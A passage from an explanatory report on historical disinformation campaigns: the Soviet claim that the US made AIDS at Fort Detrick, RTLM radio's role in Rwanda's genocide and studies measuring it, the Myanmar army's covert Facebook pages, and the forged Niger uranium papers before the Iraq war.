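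*Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) reports that the Fort Detrick story appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet-controlled press in 1987, and that media in over 80 countries repeated it in 30 languages. These figures are a rough measure of reach, since some of the repeats were probably neutral reports that Moscow was making the accusation, like one the Associated Press sent out that March.

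### Laundering the story, link by link

The State Department was not neutral, but it named papers and dates that anyone could check, and it traced one version of the story from start to finish. On 26 October 1986 the Sunday Express, a British paper, published an interview with Segal. Two other London papers refuted him within two weeks, but a Spanish magazine still printed excerpts on 14 November. A journalist at Diario Popular, an Argentine daily, took the story from the magazine on 1 February 1987. TASS, the Soviet state news agency, then reported it, citing Diario Popular. The Nigerian Concord carried the TASS report with a Buenos Aires dateline on 7 February, the same day Diario Popular retracted the story.

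A reader in Lagos therefore saw a report from Argentina that did not mention East Berlin, the Sunday Express or the rebuttals in London. The Soviet Union controlled only one link in this chain, the TASS report. Editors at the other papers need not have known they were helping anyone, since a frightening disease and a sensational story gave them reason enough to print it. Counting outlets, normally a sensible way to check a claim, would have misled a careful reader here because papers on three continents were all repeating one retired professor.

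In February 1987 the Indian paper Blitz, another pro-Soviet publication, ran an interview with Segal under the title "Yankee Business, Not Monkey Business". A paper in Nairobi published the same text in June, and one in Senegal did so in July, both without the interviewer's name or the original date, so it looked like new reporting. Both papers had received it from a press service linked to African churches, which readers had no reason to associate with Moscow.

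Money also helped the story spread. Many papers in poorer countries could not afford Western news agencies but had contracts with TASS, which kept bureaus in 66 developing countries. The State Department accused Soviet officials of paying some papers and journalists directly.

In August 1985 John Seale, a British specialist in sexually transmitted diseases, wrote in a medical journal that the virus had probably come from a monkey. After reading the Literaturnaya Gazeta articles, he began to think that someone might have made it. On 26 December Radio Moscow said that "Dr John Seale of Britain" had concluded that the virus was artificial, and cited this as support for the charge against the Pentagon. It was thus presenting a suspicion prompted by Soviet articles as the independent conclusion of a British doctor. Seale protested that he had never endorsed the charge, and pointed out that a Soviet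 laboratory could equally well have made the virus.

Soviet-bloc media also kept describing Segal as French, which made him sound less connected to the Soviet Union than he was. The Soviet Union's own leading AIDS expert, the virologist Viktor Zhdanov, contradicted the story by saying repeatedly that the virus was natural. When a reporter at a conference in Paris in June 1986 asked him whether the Americans had developed it, he replied, "Perhaps it was the Martians," an answer that TASS left out of its coverage.

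### Operation Denver and the argument about the Stasi

Many accounts call the campaign "Operation INFEKTION" and give a leading role to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service. The name is almost certainly a mistake. Selvage and Nehring trace it to Günter Bohnsack, a former Stasi officer whose office was not directly involved, and they did not find it in the East German or Bulgarian files on AIDS. In July 1986, the Stasi registered its part of the campaign as "Denver". Nobody knows why it chose that name, though Selvage wonders if an officer misremembered "Detrick" or was thinking of the soap opera *Dynasty*, which West German television showed as *Denver-Clan*.

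Scholars disagree more seriously about how much the Stasi contributed. Selvage thinks it played a central role alongside the KGB. Stasi officers told the Bulgarians they had helped copy and distribute the Harare brochure, and they apparently put the Segals in touch with friendly journalists. Geissler and Sprinkle, who searched the Stasi archive and the Segals' private papers, found no Stasi document that mentioned the story before 1986, by which time it had already appeared around the world. They conclude that the Stasi did not direct Segal, had trouble keeping track of him, and took credit for successes it had not achieved. They call the Stasi's reputation in this affair "disinformation squared", meaning disinformation about disinformation.

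The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed about 90% of its files in 1989 and 1990, so the argument may never be settled. Geissler and Sprinkle have the stronger argument on one point, since much of the case for a large Stasi role rests on its officers' boasts to their Bulgarian colleagues. Neither side has shown that anyone ordered Segal to write what he did. He always said he began the research on his own initiative, and Geissler and Sprinkle found no evidence that the KGB had influenced him, though they could not rule it out.

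### What the story did to people's health

In 2005 the researchers Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn published a telephone survey of 500 African Americans. Nearly half agreed that HIV was man-made, and more than a quarter agreed that AIDS came from a government laboratory.

These figures don't show how many people the KGB persuaded, since both ideas were circulating in the United States without its help. Selvage and Nehring suggest tracing the KGB's influence by looking for mentions of Fort Detrick, because the KGB popularised that location. Someone who names it has probably picked up the Soviet version, perhaps through several intermediaries. The survey questions did not mention Fort Detrick.

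Bogart and Thorburn also found that black men with stronger conspiracy beliefs were less likely to use condoms consistently. Selvage and Nehring quote Nicoli Nattrass, an AIDS researcher at the University of Cape Town, who writes that studies in the United States and South Africa link such beliefs to risky sex, not getting tested for HIV and not keeping up with antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus. Selvage's explanation is that people who think doctors are lying about where the virus came from see no reason to trust them about how to avoid it.

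That is plausible, but distrust could also come first. A man who distrusts doctors because of Tuskegee, or because of how they have treated him, may both avoid the clinic and find the conspiracy theory convincing. The theory would then be a symptom of his distrust and add little to the danger. Probably both happen, but studies that question people only once can't show in what proportion.

The story may have had its largest effect in South Africa. Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, and his health minister came to believe conspiracy theories they found on the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick. They rejected mainstream science on AIDS, promoted unproven remedies and delayed the introduction of antiretroviral drugs. Selvage cites an estimate that the delay contributed to up to 300,000 additional deaths. In the best-known calculation, published in 2008, Pride Chigwedere and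 colleagues at Harvard estimated more than 330,000 deaths from 2000 to 2005. They compared the number of people who received the drugs with the number a feasible programme could have reached.

Their figure is for the harm done by the delay, whatever caused it, and the Soviet story was at most one cause among several. Mbeki was best known for questioning whether HIV caused AIDS. That doubt came from dissident Western scientists, and it fits badly with the Fort Detrick story, since a virus that doesn't cause AIDS would be useless as a weapon. The KGB's story may have added to his general distrust of Western medicine, but nobody has shown that he would have acted differently without it.

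Selvage and Nehring write that the KGB and the Stasi bear "at least some responsibility" for the harm that AIDS conspiracy theories did to public health. This seems fair, and it is enough to make the campaign consequential. But the evidence is weaker than it is for tobacco, and blaming the KGB for all 300,000 deaths goes far beyond it.

### The Active Measures Working Group

By the late 1970s the American government had almost stopped answering Soviet disinformation. State Department officials usually thought a reply would only "dignify" it, according to Dennis Kux, the diplomat who became the first chairman of the Active Measures Working Group in 1981. The group was a part-time committee with no budget, made up of people from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency, which handled American public relations abroad.

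The group called its method "Report-Analyze-Publicize". Information Agency staff overseas sent in suspicious stories and documents. Analysts in Washington looked for mistakes, such as an outdated system for numbering cables or a place name spelled as a Russian speaker would transliterate it. If the evidence was good enough, the group published it. Kux wanted each case to be strong enough to "get a grand jury indictment" because a TASS official had picked apart the group's analysis at an early press conference.

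This caution saved the group from at least one embarrassment. In 1983 it came close to telling a CBS journalist that the Soviets had faked a recording of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The British rock band Crass later admitted to making it.

In October 1981 the group published its first document, a four-page overview of Soviet methods, and the State Department sent out 14,000 copies. By autumn 1985 the group had produced 20 unclassified documents, and its members had visited more than 20 countries to brief officials and journalists. Its clearest success came before the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles, when African Olympic committees received threatening letters that appeared to come from the Ku Klux Klan. An FBI source inside the KGB confirmed that the KGB had written them. The group made this public, and no African country withdrew its athletes.

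The group was not free to pursue every forgery. When a faked transcript about tank sales to Saudi Arabia turned out to be the work of Israel, an ally, the group was "basically told to 'go away and shut up'", Kux recalled.

The group's chairman retired the autumn that Literaturnaya Gazeta took up the AIDS story, and the group had no settled leader until Kathleen Bailey, a political scientist from the Information Agency, took over in 1986. At Representative Newt Gingrich's urging, Congress had by then demanded a public report on active measures. The group's second such report, in August 1987, devoted a chapter to AIDS. The chapter traced the story from the Sunday Express to Nigeria, and set out Zhdanov's denials and the reasons nobody could have built the virus as Segal described. The US State Department's *AIDS Disinformation* (1987), a cable about the latest Soviet coverage, went to every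 American embassy and consulate the same month.

Diplomats had been challenging the story one newspaper at a time. The American ambassador in Moscow wrote to Literaturnaya Gazeta, which neither printed his letter nor answered it. Many editors elsewhere said they had not known the story came from communist media, and some printed corrections. Even the Moroccan Communist Party's daily ran a full rebuttal.

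American health officials had more tangible leverage because the Soviet Union was by now finding its own AIDS cases and its scientists wanted to work with American researchers. In April 1987 a delegation that included the US Surgeon General told its Soviet counterparts that joint research on AIDS would be impossible while the campaign continued.

### Moscow backs away

In late October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met the American secretary of state, George Shultz. Gorbachev held up a heavily underlined copy of the group's report and complained that it amounted to "nourishing hatred" for his country. Shultz, who had not read the report, refused to apologise for it and told him the Soviet claims about AIDS were "bum dope". On 30 October the Soviet Union promised to disavow the accusation, and Soviet scientists did so in the official media the following month.

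Schoen and Lamb credit this exchange, and therefore the group's report, with the change of policy. Gorbachev's anger is good evidence that the exposure hurt. But he had other reasons to drop the story. His experts had never believed it, and in May the Soviet delegation to the World Health Organization had voted for a resolution that called the virus naturally occurring. He also wanted better relations with Washington. According to Schoen and Lamb, six years of exposure had not made the Soviets less willing to fabricate documents and stories. The publicity seems to have worked in 1987 because it reached a leader who had begun to care what the West thought of him.

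Moscow could stop TASS from spreading the story, but by then many people were telling it without Soviet help. In 1989 West German public television showed a documentary that featured the Segals three times, and Britain's Channel Four broadcast an English version the next year. The Stasi claimed to have secretly helped pay for the film, but the filmmakers strenuously deny this. Soviet propagandists had borrowed from American conspiracy theorists, who were now also borrowing from them. Robert Strecker, a California doctor, had his own theory that American cancer researchers had combined a cattle virus with visna, and in a 1988 video he cited Segal as someone with compatible views.

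Corrections did not address the grievances that had made the story believable, and many people who had heard the story never saw the corrections. In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role. Mbeki, who took office seven years later, still found the Fort Detrick story on the internet and believed it. Russian state media later made the same claim about Ebola.

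## Radio in Rwanda and Facebook in Myanmar

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and ordinary civilians in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, about three-quarters of the Tutsi in the country. They also killed thousands of members of the Hutu majority who opposed the slaughter. The country's most popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), urged its listeners to join in. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, which gave researchers a natural experiment that the tobacco and AIDS campaigns lacked.

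### Who ran the station

Hutu politicians had governed Rwanda since independence in 1962. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. Opposition parties joined the government in 1992 and pushed the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, to be less partisan. Hutu hardliners then created their own station, RTLM, according to Human Rights Watch's *Propaganda and Practice*. It began broadcasting in the summer of 1993, around the time President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement with the rebels.

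RTLM was nominally private, but Habyarimana was the largest shareholder, and its fifty founders included two government ministers and a vice-president of the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. The station used equipment belonging to government ministries, and it broadcast on Radio Rwanda's frequencies in the mornings, when Radio Rwanda was off the air. In *The Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), a United Nations court, found that Nahimana and Barayagwiza effectively controlled the management. It described Nahimana as a history professor who wrote editorials and gave journalists texts to read out, and Barayagwiza, a lawyer at the foreign ministry, as his second in command.

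Nahimana was supervising Radio Rwanda in March 1992 when it falsely warned that Tutsi were about to murder Hutu leaders in the Bugesera region. The warning was meant to set off massacres of Tutsi there.

RTLM quickly won a large audience with Congolese pop songs, phone-ins and gossip that nobody checked. The director of Radio Rwanda at the time compared the station to friends talking over banana beer in a bar, where nothing they said had to be true.

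### Accusation in a mirror

The central falsehood was that the Tutsi as a people, not only the rebels, were plotting to enslave or exterminate the Hutu. The newspaper Kangura had printed this claim since 1990. By mid-1993, propagandists were claiming that the rebels meant to kill 4.5 million Hutu, and during the genocide they claimed that Tutsi had dug pits under their floors to hold Hutu corpses. RTLM repeated many of the newspapers' themes, sometimes in the same words. In March 1994, it and Kangura ran a competition whose answers were all in the paper's back issues.

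Human Rights Watch describes a mimeographed note, found in southern Rwanda, in which an anonymous propagandist passes on lessons from a French book about advertising and propaganda. The propagandist recommends staging events and using "accusation in a mirror", accusing the enemy of whatever your own side is planning. Nobody has shown that RTLM's staff had read the note, but they used the technique so regularly that Rwandans learned to listen to the station's accusations for signs of what the ruling party and its allies would do next.

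The claims were easier to believe because they drew on real events. The Tutsi-dominated army in neighbouring Burundi had slaughtered tens of thousands of Hutu in 1972. In February 1993 the RPF broke a ceasefire and killed hundreds of civilians, and propagandists claimed it had killed 40,200.

On 6 April 1994 someone shot down Habyarimana's plane. Hardliners seized the government within days, and RTLM in effect became its voice. From then on announcers combined false claims with threats and instructions. They called Tutsi cockroaches, told Hutu to "kill or be killed", and made clear that the authorities would treat anyone who refused as an accomplice of the enemy. They read out the names of people to hunt and sometimes said where to find them. They also encouraged Tutsi in hiding to go home or come to the roadblocks, where militiamen killed them.

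That last message was plainly disinformation, since the announcers were lying to the victims. The story of a general Tutsi plot was also disinformation, because its promoters staged evidence for it and so either knew it was false or did not care. Individual announcers may have believed it, but the managers had little excuse. The information minister complained to the station in October 1993 and then summoned Nahimana and Barayagwiza to two meetings, where they admitted that their journalists had made mistakes and promised to correct them. RTLM then ridiculed the minister on air. He and his family were murdered on 7 April 1994.

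But not everything RTLM broadcast was disinformation. An order to kill is neither true nor false, and a victim's address can be accurate. The announcement that nobody would punish killers was also accurate, and it may have been one of the most dangerous things a listener could learn. Any effect of the station therefore came from the whole mixture, and no one can say how much smaller it would have been without the lies.

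The tribunal convicted Nahimana, Barayagwiza and Kangura's editor, Hassan Ngeze, of genocide and incitement to genocide, among other crimes. ICTR's *Three Media Leaders convicted for Genocide* reports sentences of life for Nahimana and Ngeze and 35 years for Barayagwiza. The appeal judges reversed some findings and reduced the sentences to 30 years for Nahimana, 32 for Barayagwiza and 35 for Ngeze, according to the International Crimes Database's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*. The trial judges had found that broadcasting people's names contributed "to varying degrees" to some of their deaths, but as a criminal court they did not need to determine how much of the whole genocide the station caused.

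### What the hills made it possible to measure

The best attempt to work that out is *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott. He used the records of the local gacaca courts, which Rwanda set up in 2001 to try the hundreds of thousands of people accused of taking part in the genocide. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people as organisers or members of militias and similar groups, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals. He could match these records with population data for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

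RTLM had one transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a weaker one in the capital, Kigali. Radio-engineering software predicted whether the signal reached each 90-metre square of the country, which gave the share of each village's area with reception. The hardliners probably put their transmitters where they expected the most support, which would distort a simple comparison of villages with good and bad reception. So Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same commune, the next administrative unit up, and adjusted for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. Most of the remaining difference in reception came from whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter. In these comparisons, reception was unrelated to population, distance from roads and the other village characteristics he could check.

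The main equation relates the logarithm of the number of people prosecuted in a village to the share of its area with radio reception. The coefficient is between 0.48 and 0.53, which means that a village with full reception had 62% to 69% more prosecutions than a similar village with none. But few villages came close to full reception. About a fifth had none, the median village had reception over only a tenth of its land, and just 104 villages had it over at least half. A more realistic comparison is between villages one standard deviation apart in reception, which differed in prosecutions by 12% to 13%.

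RTLM went off the air when the genocide ended, and reception of Radio Rwanda, which kept broadcasting, had no significant effect on prosecutions. This makes it less likely that good RTLM reception went with more prosecutions for a reason unrelated to propaganda, such as people with radios hearing more about the courts after the war. A household survey from 1999 and 2000 provided a check that did not depend on the courts. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, mainly sons, which fits what is known about the killers targeting males.

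The broadcasts also affected places that could not receive them. Militia violence in a village was higher when more of the people living within ten kilometres had reception, while reception further away made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that militia violence rose 48% for each standard-deviation increase in reception among these neighbours. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about a quarter of that figure. Violence by individuals did not increase with neighbours' reception.

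He then used these results to estimate how many people would have taken part without RTLM. He attributed about 51,000 of the prosecuted perpetrators, or 9.9% of the total, to the station.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Share attributed to RTLM | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 29.0% | 22,000 |
| Individual | 433,000 | 6.5% | 28,000 |

Of the 22,000 militia members, about 16,000 joined because of radio reception in neighbouring villages and 6,000 because of reception in their own. Spillovers were therefore much larger than the direct effect for militia violence, but not for the genocide as a whole, because all 28,000 individual perpetrators count toward the direct effect.

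These are counts of people prosecuted, not people killed. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of who took part. Where the killing was most thorough, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, which would make the estimate too low.

### Knowing that the neighbours are listening

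A broadcast could cause violence by persuading people that Tutsi were dangerous, or by telling them what others were about to do. A man who would never attack a neighbour alone may join a crowd, and attackers in Rwanda usually went in groups, averaging 116 people in one study. A man listening to RTLM in a bar learned what the announcer wanted, and he knew that everyone else there had heard it too and might act on it. He could doubt the story about the pits and still conclude that an attack was coming and that he would be safer among the attackers.

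*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa 2009), the working paper behind the 2014 study, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each person has private information about what he would gain from violence, and those with a radio also receive a shared public signal. The signal changes their estimates of the gain and of how many others will join. If joining becomes more attractive as more people join, propaganda should have little effect until a large part of the village can hear it, when its effect should jump. It should also work best where Hutu greatly outnumbered Tutsi. If people would rather leave the killing to others, the pattern should be different. The results fitted the first pattern, and the paper concluded that RTLM worked partly by helping people coordinate.

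By 2014 the evidence for coordination was less consistent. Only militia violence rose suddenly at high levels of reception, with wide margins of error, and only individual violence showed the stronger effect where there were few Tutsi. If coordination were the whole explanation, both patterns should have appeared in the same kind of violence. The published study leaves the mechanism open, since RTLM may also have convinced listeners that killers would go unpunished, and news of the broadcasts may have spread by word of mouth. Coordination is still a plausible part of the explanation, especially for the militias.

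Education seems to have weakened the effect. Where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the effect of full reception was about half as large. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this was because people who could read had access to some of the thirty or more independent newspapers, though schooling may also have made people more critical of what they heard.

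### Did reception mean listening?

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that the study measures where people could receive RTLM, not whether they listened. Only about 20% of the population had reception by the study's measure, yet 34% of households owned a radio. Rwandans also listened in bars, at work and at neighbours' houses, and many farmed on slopes where the signal was better than at home. Danning repeats a story from Li (2004) about a militiaman who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard.

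This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but it doesn't show that they are too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, the villages differed less in exposure than the map suggests, and the comparison would normally understate the effect. The error would exaggerate the effect only if it followed some pattern related to violence. For example, Danning suggests that the shape of the local hills may have influenced both the predicted signal and where people built their houses, but nobody has shown that this happened.

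Danning also tested whether reception helps predict violence. Given two random villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without it. That is a little troubling, but a real cause can add almost nothing to a forecast when many other things matter more. An effect of 12% per standard deviation could easily be hard to detect among the large differences between villages. Hollie Nyseth Brehm, whom Danning cites, found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing across whole communes. However, her comparison leaves out the differences within communes on which the 2014 study depends.

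### What the perpetrators said

In 2002, the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 Rwandan prisons. He reports in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that about 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part in the genocide. Nobody named it as the main reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person. Local officials and violent young men formed a core, then went from house to house and through bars and markets to recruit others. The denials are more believable because convicted perpetrators have some motive to blame the radio.

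The timing also counts against a dominant role for RTLM. Most of the killing was over by early May, but the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from the middle of May onwards. The violence also did not reliably start first in the areas where Straus thought the signal was strongest. Neither point is conclusive, because only four of the 34 broadcast transcripts Straus analysed definitely came from the worst month, and he had to guess at the station's range. He used the testimony of a technician who thought the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the one in Kigali, but according to government data in the 2014 study, it was ten times as powerful.

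Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than their titles and headlines suggest. The 15% of perpetrators who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led attacks and committed more violence. They may have been the most extreme men to begin with, but if RTLM incited even some of them, it could have affected many people who never listened. A man whom a militia leader fetched from his house could truthfully say that radio had not incited him, even if it had incited the leader. One killer described in the 2014 study recalled that the enthusiasm of militia reinforcements from outside was the "toughest pressure" on the local men, which fits the spillovers between villages.

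Straus concludes that RTLM had "marginal and conditional effects", and the same words appear in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), published five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's study. A tenth of the participation is marginal only compared with the popular image of Rwandans holding a machete in one hand and a radio in the other, since it still means tens of thousands of perpetrators. The number could be well above or below 51,000, but the evidence that the broadcasts increased participation is strong.

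Even on Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, about 90% of participation is not attributable to RTLM. Hardliners controlled the army, the militias and a state that reached into every village. They were also fighting a civil war and could recruit people face to face. Propaganda played a part in the 90% too, but the study compares places with more and less RTLM reception, so it can't detect the influence of Kangura, party rallies or years of teaching in schools that Hutu and Tutsi were different peoples. It would also miss any effect that RTLM had on the whole country at once, for example by strengthening hardliners in the capital. On the other hand, if someone had silenced RTLM, the new government might have used Radio Rwanda instead, and some of the 51,000 might have joined anyway.

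### Facebook and the Rohingya

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The following year, a UN fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and said senior generals should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

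Myanmar's army had been running an influence operation on Facebook for years. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on it. They built pages about pop stars, models and other popular subjects without revealing who ran them, then used them to spread false stories about Muslims, including photographs of corpses that they passed off as victims of massacres by Rohingya. In September 2017 military intelligence used such accounts to warn Buddhists of imminent jihadist attacks, while telling Muslims that Buddhist monks were organising protests against them. Unlike RTLM's listeners, who knew roughly whose side the station was on, people who followed a page about a singer had no reason to think they were hearing from the army.

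In August 2018 Facebook took down pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers in total. Some belonged to military figures and organisations, including Myanmar's commander-in-chief. Dozens of others were supposedly independent news and opinion pages that secretly promoted the army's messages. Until then Facebook had been badly equipped to notice them. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing its posts could speak Burmese, although millions of people in Myanmar already used the site.

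The UN mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. In November 2018, Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR and accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the site to "incite offline violence". This admission doesn't establish how much violence the posts caused, which the UN mission said needed a thorough independent investigation. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

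Nobody has produced an estimate for Myanmar comparable to the one for Rwanda, and producing one would be very hard. Hills affect phone signals too, but people choose whether to join Facebook and which pages to follow, and two users in the same house can see completely different posts. Only Facebook has full records of who saw what. Myanmar also has nothing like the gacaca records to show how many people in each village took part in the violence. It refused to let UN investigators in, and the army had burned many of the villages they would have needed to visit.

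Even with better data, comparing villages might miss the main effect. Soldiers did much of the killing, and they went where their commanders sent them, whether or not the people nearby used Facebook. The covert pages probably mattered more by persuading the Buddhist majority elsewhere to support or tolerate the military's campaign. If so, there is no unaffected group to compare against, as was also true of the tobacco campaign.

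Danning cites one study that found less violent conflict in parts of Myanmar with more mobile phone coverage. It appeared in 2017, too early to cover the army's campaign that August. Phone coverage is also a poor guide to who saw the army's posts, even poorer than radio reception is to who heard RTLM.

The link between a false post and violence is clearer in a much smaller case. In July 2014 a nationalist monk, Ashin Wirathu, helped spread a false accusation on Facebook that a Muslim teashop owner in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. A mob gathered at the teashop, and two men died in the riots that followed.

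## False claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion

The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. In public, they justified the invasion mainly by claiming that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and was again trying to build a nuclear one. Investigators searched the country after the invasion and found no stockpiles and no active programme. The war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The false claims had most of their effect on intelligence analysts, officials, legislators and journalists, a much smaller group than the mass audience the propagandists in Rwanda and Myanmar needed.

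In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told Congress in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones, and could have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. "These assessments were all wrong," according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, published in 2005 by a panel that President George W. Bush appointed to explain the failure. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and analysts were so determined not to let Saddam fool them again that they became easy to fool into overestimating his weapons.

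### The Niger papers

The crudest deception was a set of forged papers, about a dozen pages long, recording a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq.

The CIA first learned of the forgery's contents second-hand, from three reports that a foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's, sent in late 2001 and early 2002. They said Niger had agreed to supply 500 tons of yellowcake, which is lightly processed uranium ore, and one included what the service called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. The reports were typed and did not show stamps, letterheads or signatures, so the CIA's analysts could not see most of the evidence of forgery. The reports did repeat one of the forger's mistakes, a Friday date labeled as a Wednesday, but apparently nobody checked it.

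The sale was improbable anyway. Cirincione (2004), in *Niger Uranium*, points out that 500 tons was about a sixth of Niger's yearly output, and that a French-led consortium controlled the mines and sold the ore before it was mined. Iraq also already had more than 500 tons of uranium under seal. In March 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau told other agencies that the story was not credible.

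The CIA had just sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador, to Niger to ask about the reported sale of uranium to Iraq. Former officials there told Wilson they knew of no contract. But one of them, a former prime minister, said he had thought the Iraqis wanted to discuss uranium at a meeting in 1999, and that he had let the matter drop. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* (2004), most analysts thought Wilson's findings made the sale more credible, while State Department analysts thought the findings supported their doubts.

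The October estimate therefore included a statement that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. The State Department's analysts wrote a dissent calling the claim "highly dubious", but in the rush to finish, the editors mistakenly put the dissent in the section on aluminium tubes.

On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the papers themselves to the American embassy in Rome. The State Department's analysts soon warned colleagues elsewhere that they seriously doubted the papers were genuine. The CIA officers who received copies didn't keep them or send them to headquarters, because the embassy had already sent a set to the State Department. The agency's weapons analysts didn't ask for copies for several months, and when they got them, they missed what *Niger Conclusions* calls "obvious problems".

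The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* records that George Tenet, the CIA's director, telephoned Stephen Hadley, the White House's deputy national security adviser, to get the uranium claim removed from a speech Bush was due to give on 7 October. The CIA also sent two memos, and the speechwriters cut the line.

The uranium claim returned less than four months later, in the State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam had recently sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". Nobody at the CIA had asked the White House to remove the claim, and Tenet had not read the speech. Hadley later admitted that it should have been cut from this speech, as it had been from the October one.

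### What the inspectors saw

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were back in Iraq on behalf of the UN, asked Washington for its evidence in December 2002 but did not receive it until 4 February 2003. Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team, was travelling constantly with its director at the time. In an interview for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series by the American government laboratory PNNL, Baute recalls that on the day he finally had a couple of hours to read the papers, "it was obvious that these documents were wrong".

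CNN (2003) and the WMD Commission describe the mistakes:

- A letter dated October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. (CNN has him 14 years out of office by the date on the letter, but the 14 years run to 2003.)
- The writing paper for that letter came from a military government of the 1980s.
- The signature of Niger's president looked "childlike" and was clearly not his.
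- The text of the agreement cited a law that was out of date.
- One paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.
- The forger had misspelled words and got the titles of officials and government bodies wrong.

Baute's team compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that the papers were fake, and outside experts agreed. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the Security Council that they were "not authentic", according to the agency's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Four days later the CIA said it did not dispute this. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that the IAEA was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme, and the invasion began that week.

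Baute thinks such a bad forgery got so far because people inside national agencies shaped their work to please their superiors, who wanted proof that Iraq had restarted its programme. Another explanation is that everyone left the checking to somebody else. The White House relied on the British, and the CIA's officers in Rome assumed the State Department was handling it. The two explanations fit together, because people usually find time to check a claim they dislike, as the State Department's analysts did.

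Other countries seemed to confirm the story. In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger and believed it. In March 2003 the US government learned that the French had relied on the same forgeries. This was in effect information laundering, though nobody has shown that anyone planned it.

Secrecy also helped the forged Niger papers last longer, because the people most likely to spot the wrong minister, such as officials in Niger, did not get to see them. The papers were no better made than the fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, which lasted only minutes because anybody could look at it and point out the melting fence.

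The British government never withdrew its claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Tony Blair, the prime minister, said the claim rested on separate intelligence, apparently about a visit to Niger by Iraqi officials in 1999, and an official inquiry under Lord Butler called it "well-founded" in 2004. The visit did take place, but the former head of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme said the envoy had gone to invite Niger's president to Iraq, according to a later Senate report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Saddam's Man in Niger*. The British may have been sincere, but they have not published their intelligence, and after the war American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad.

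The forgery was less important than its fame suggests. The October estimate left uranium out of its key judgements, and Congress authorised the war that month, well before the State of the Union address. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, did not mention Niger when he presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. No official inquiry has publicly established who forged the papers, or whether they wanted a war or just money, and the Senate committee left those questions to the FBI.

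### Curveball and the aluminium tubes

Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for germ weapons. Almost everything the Americans believed about these factories came from one man, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency did not try to check whether he was telling the truth. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought checking was the analysts' job.

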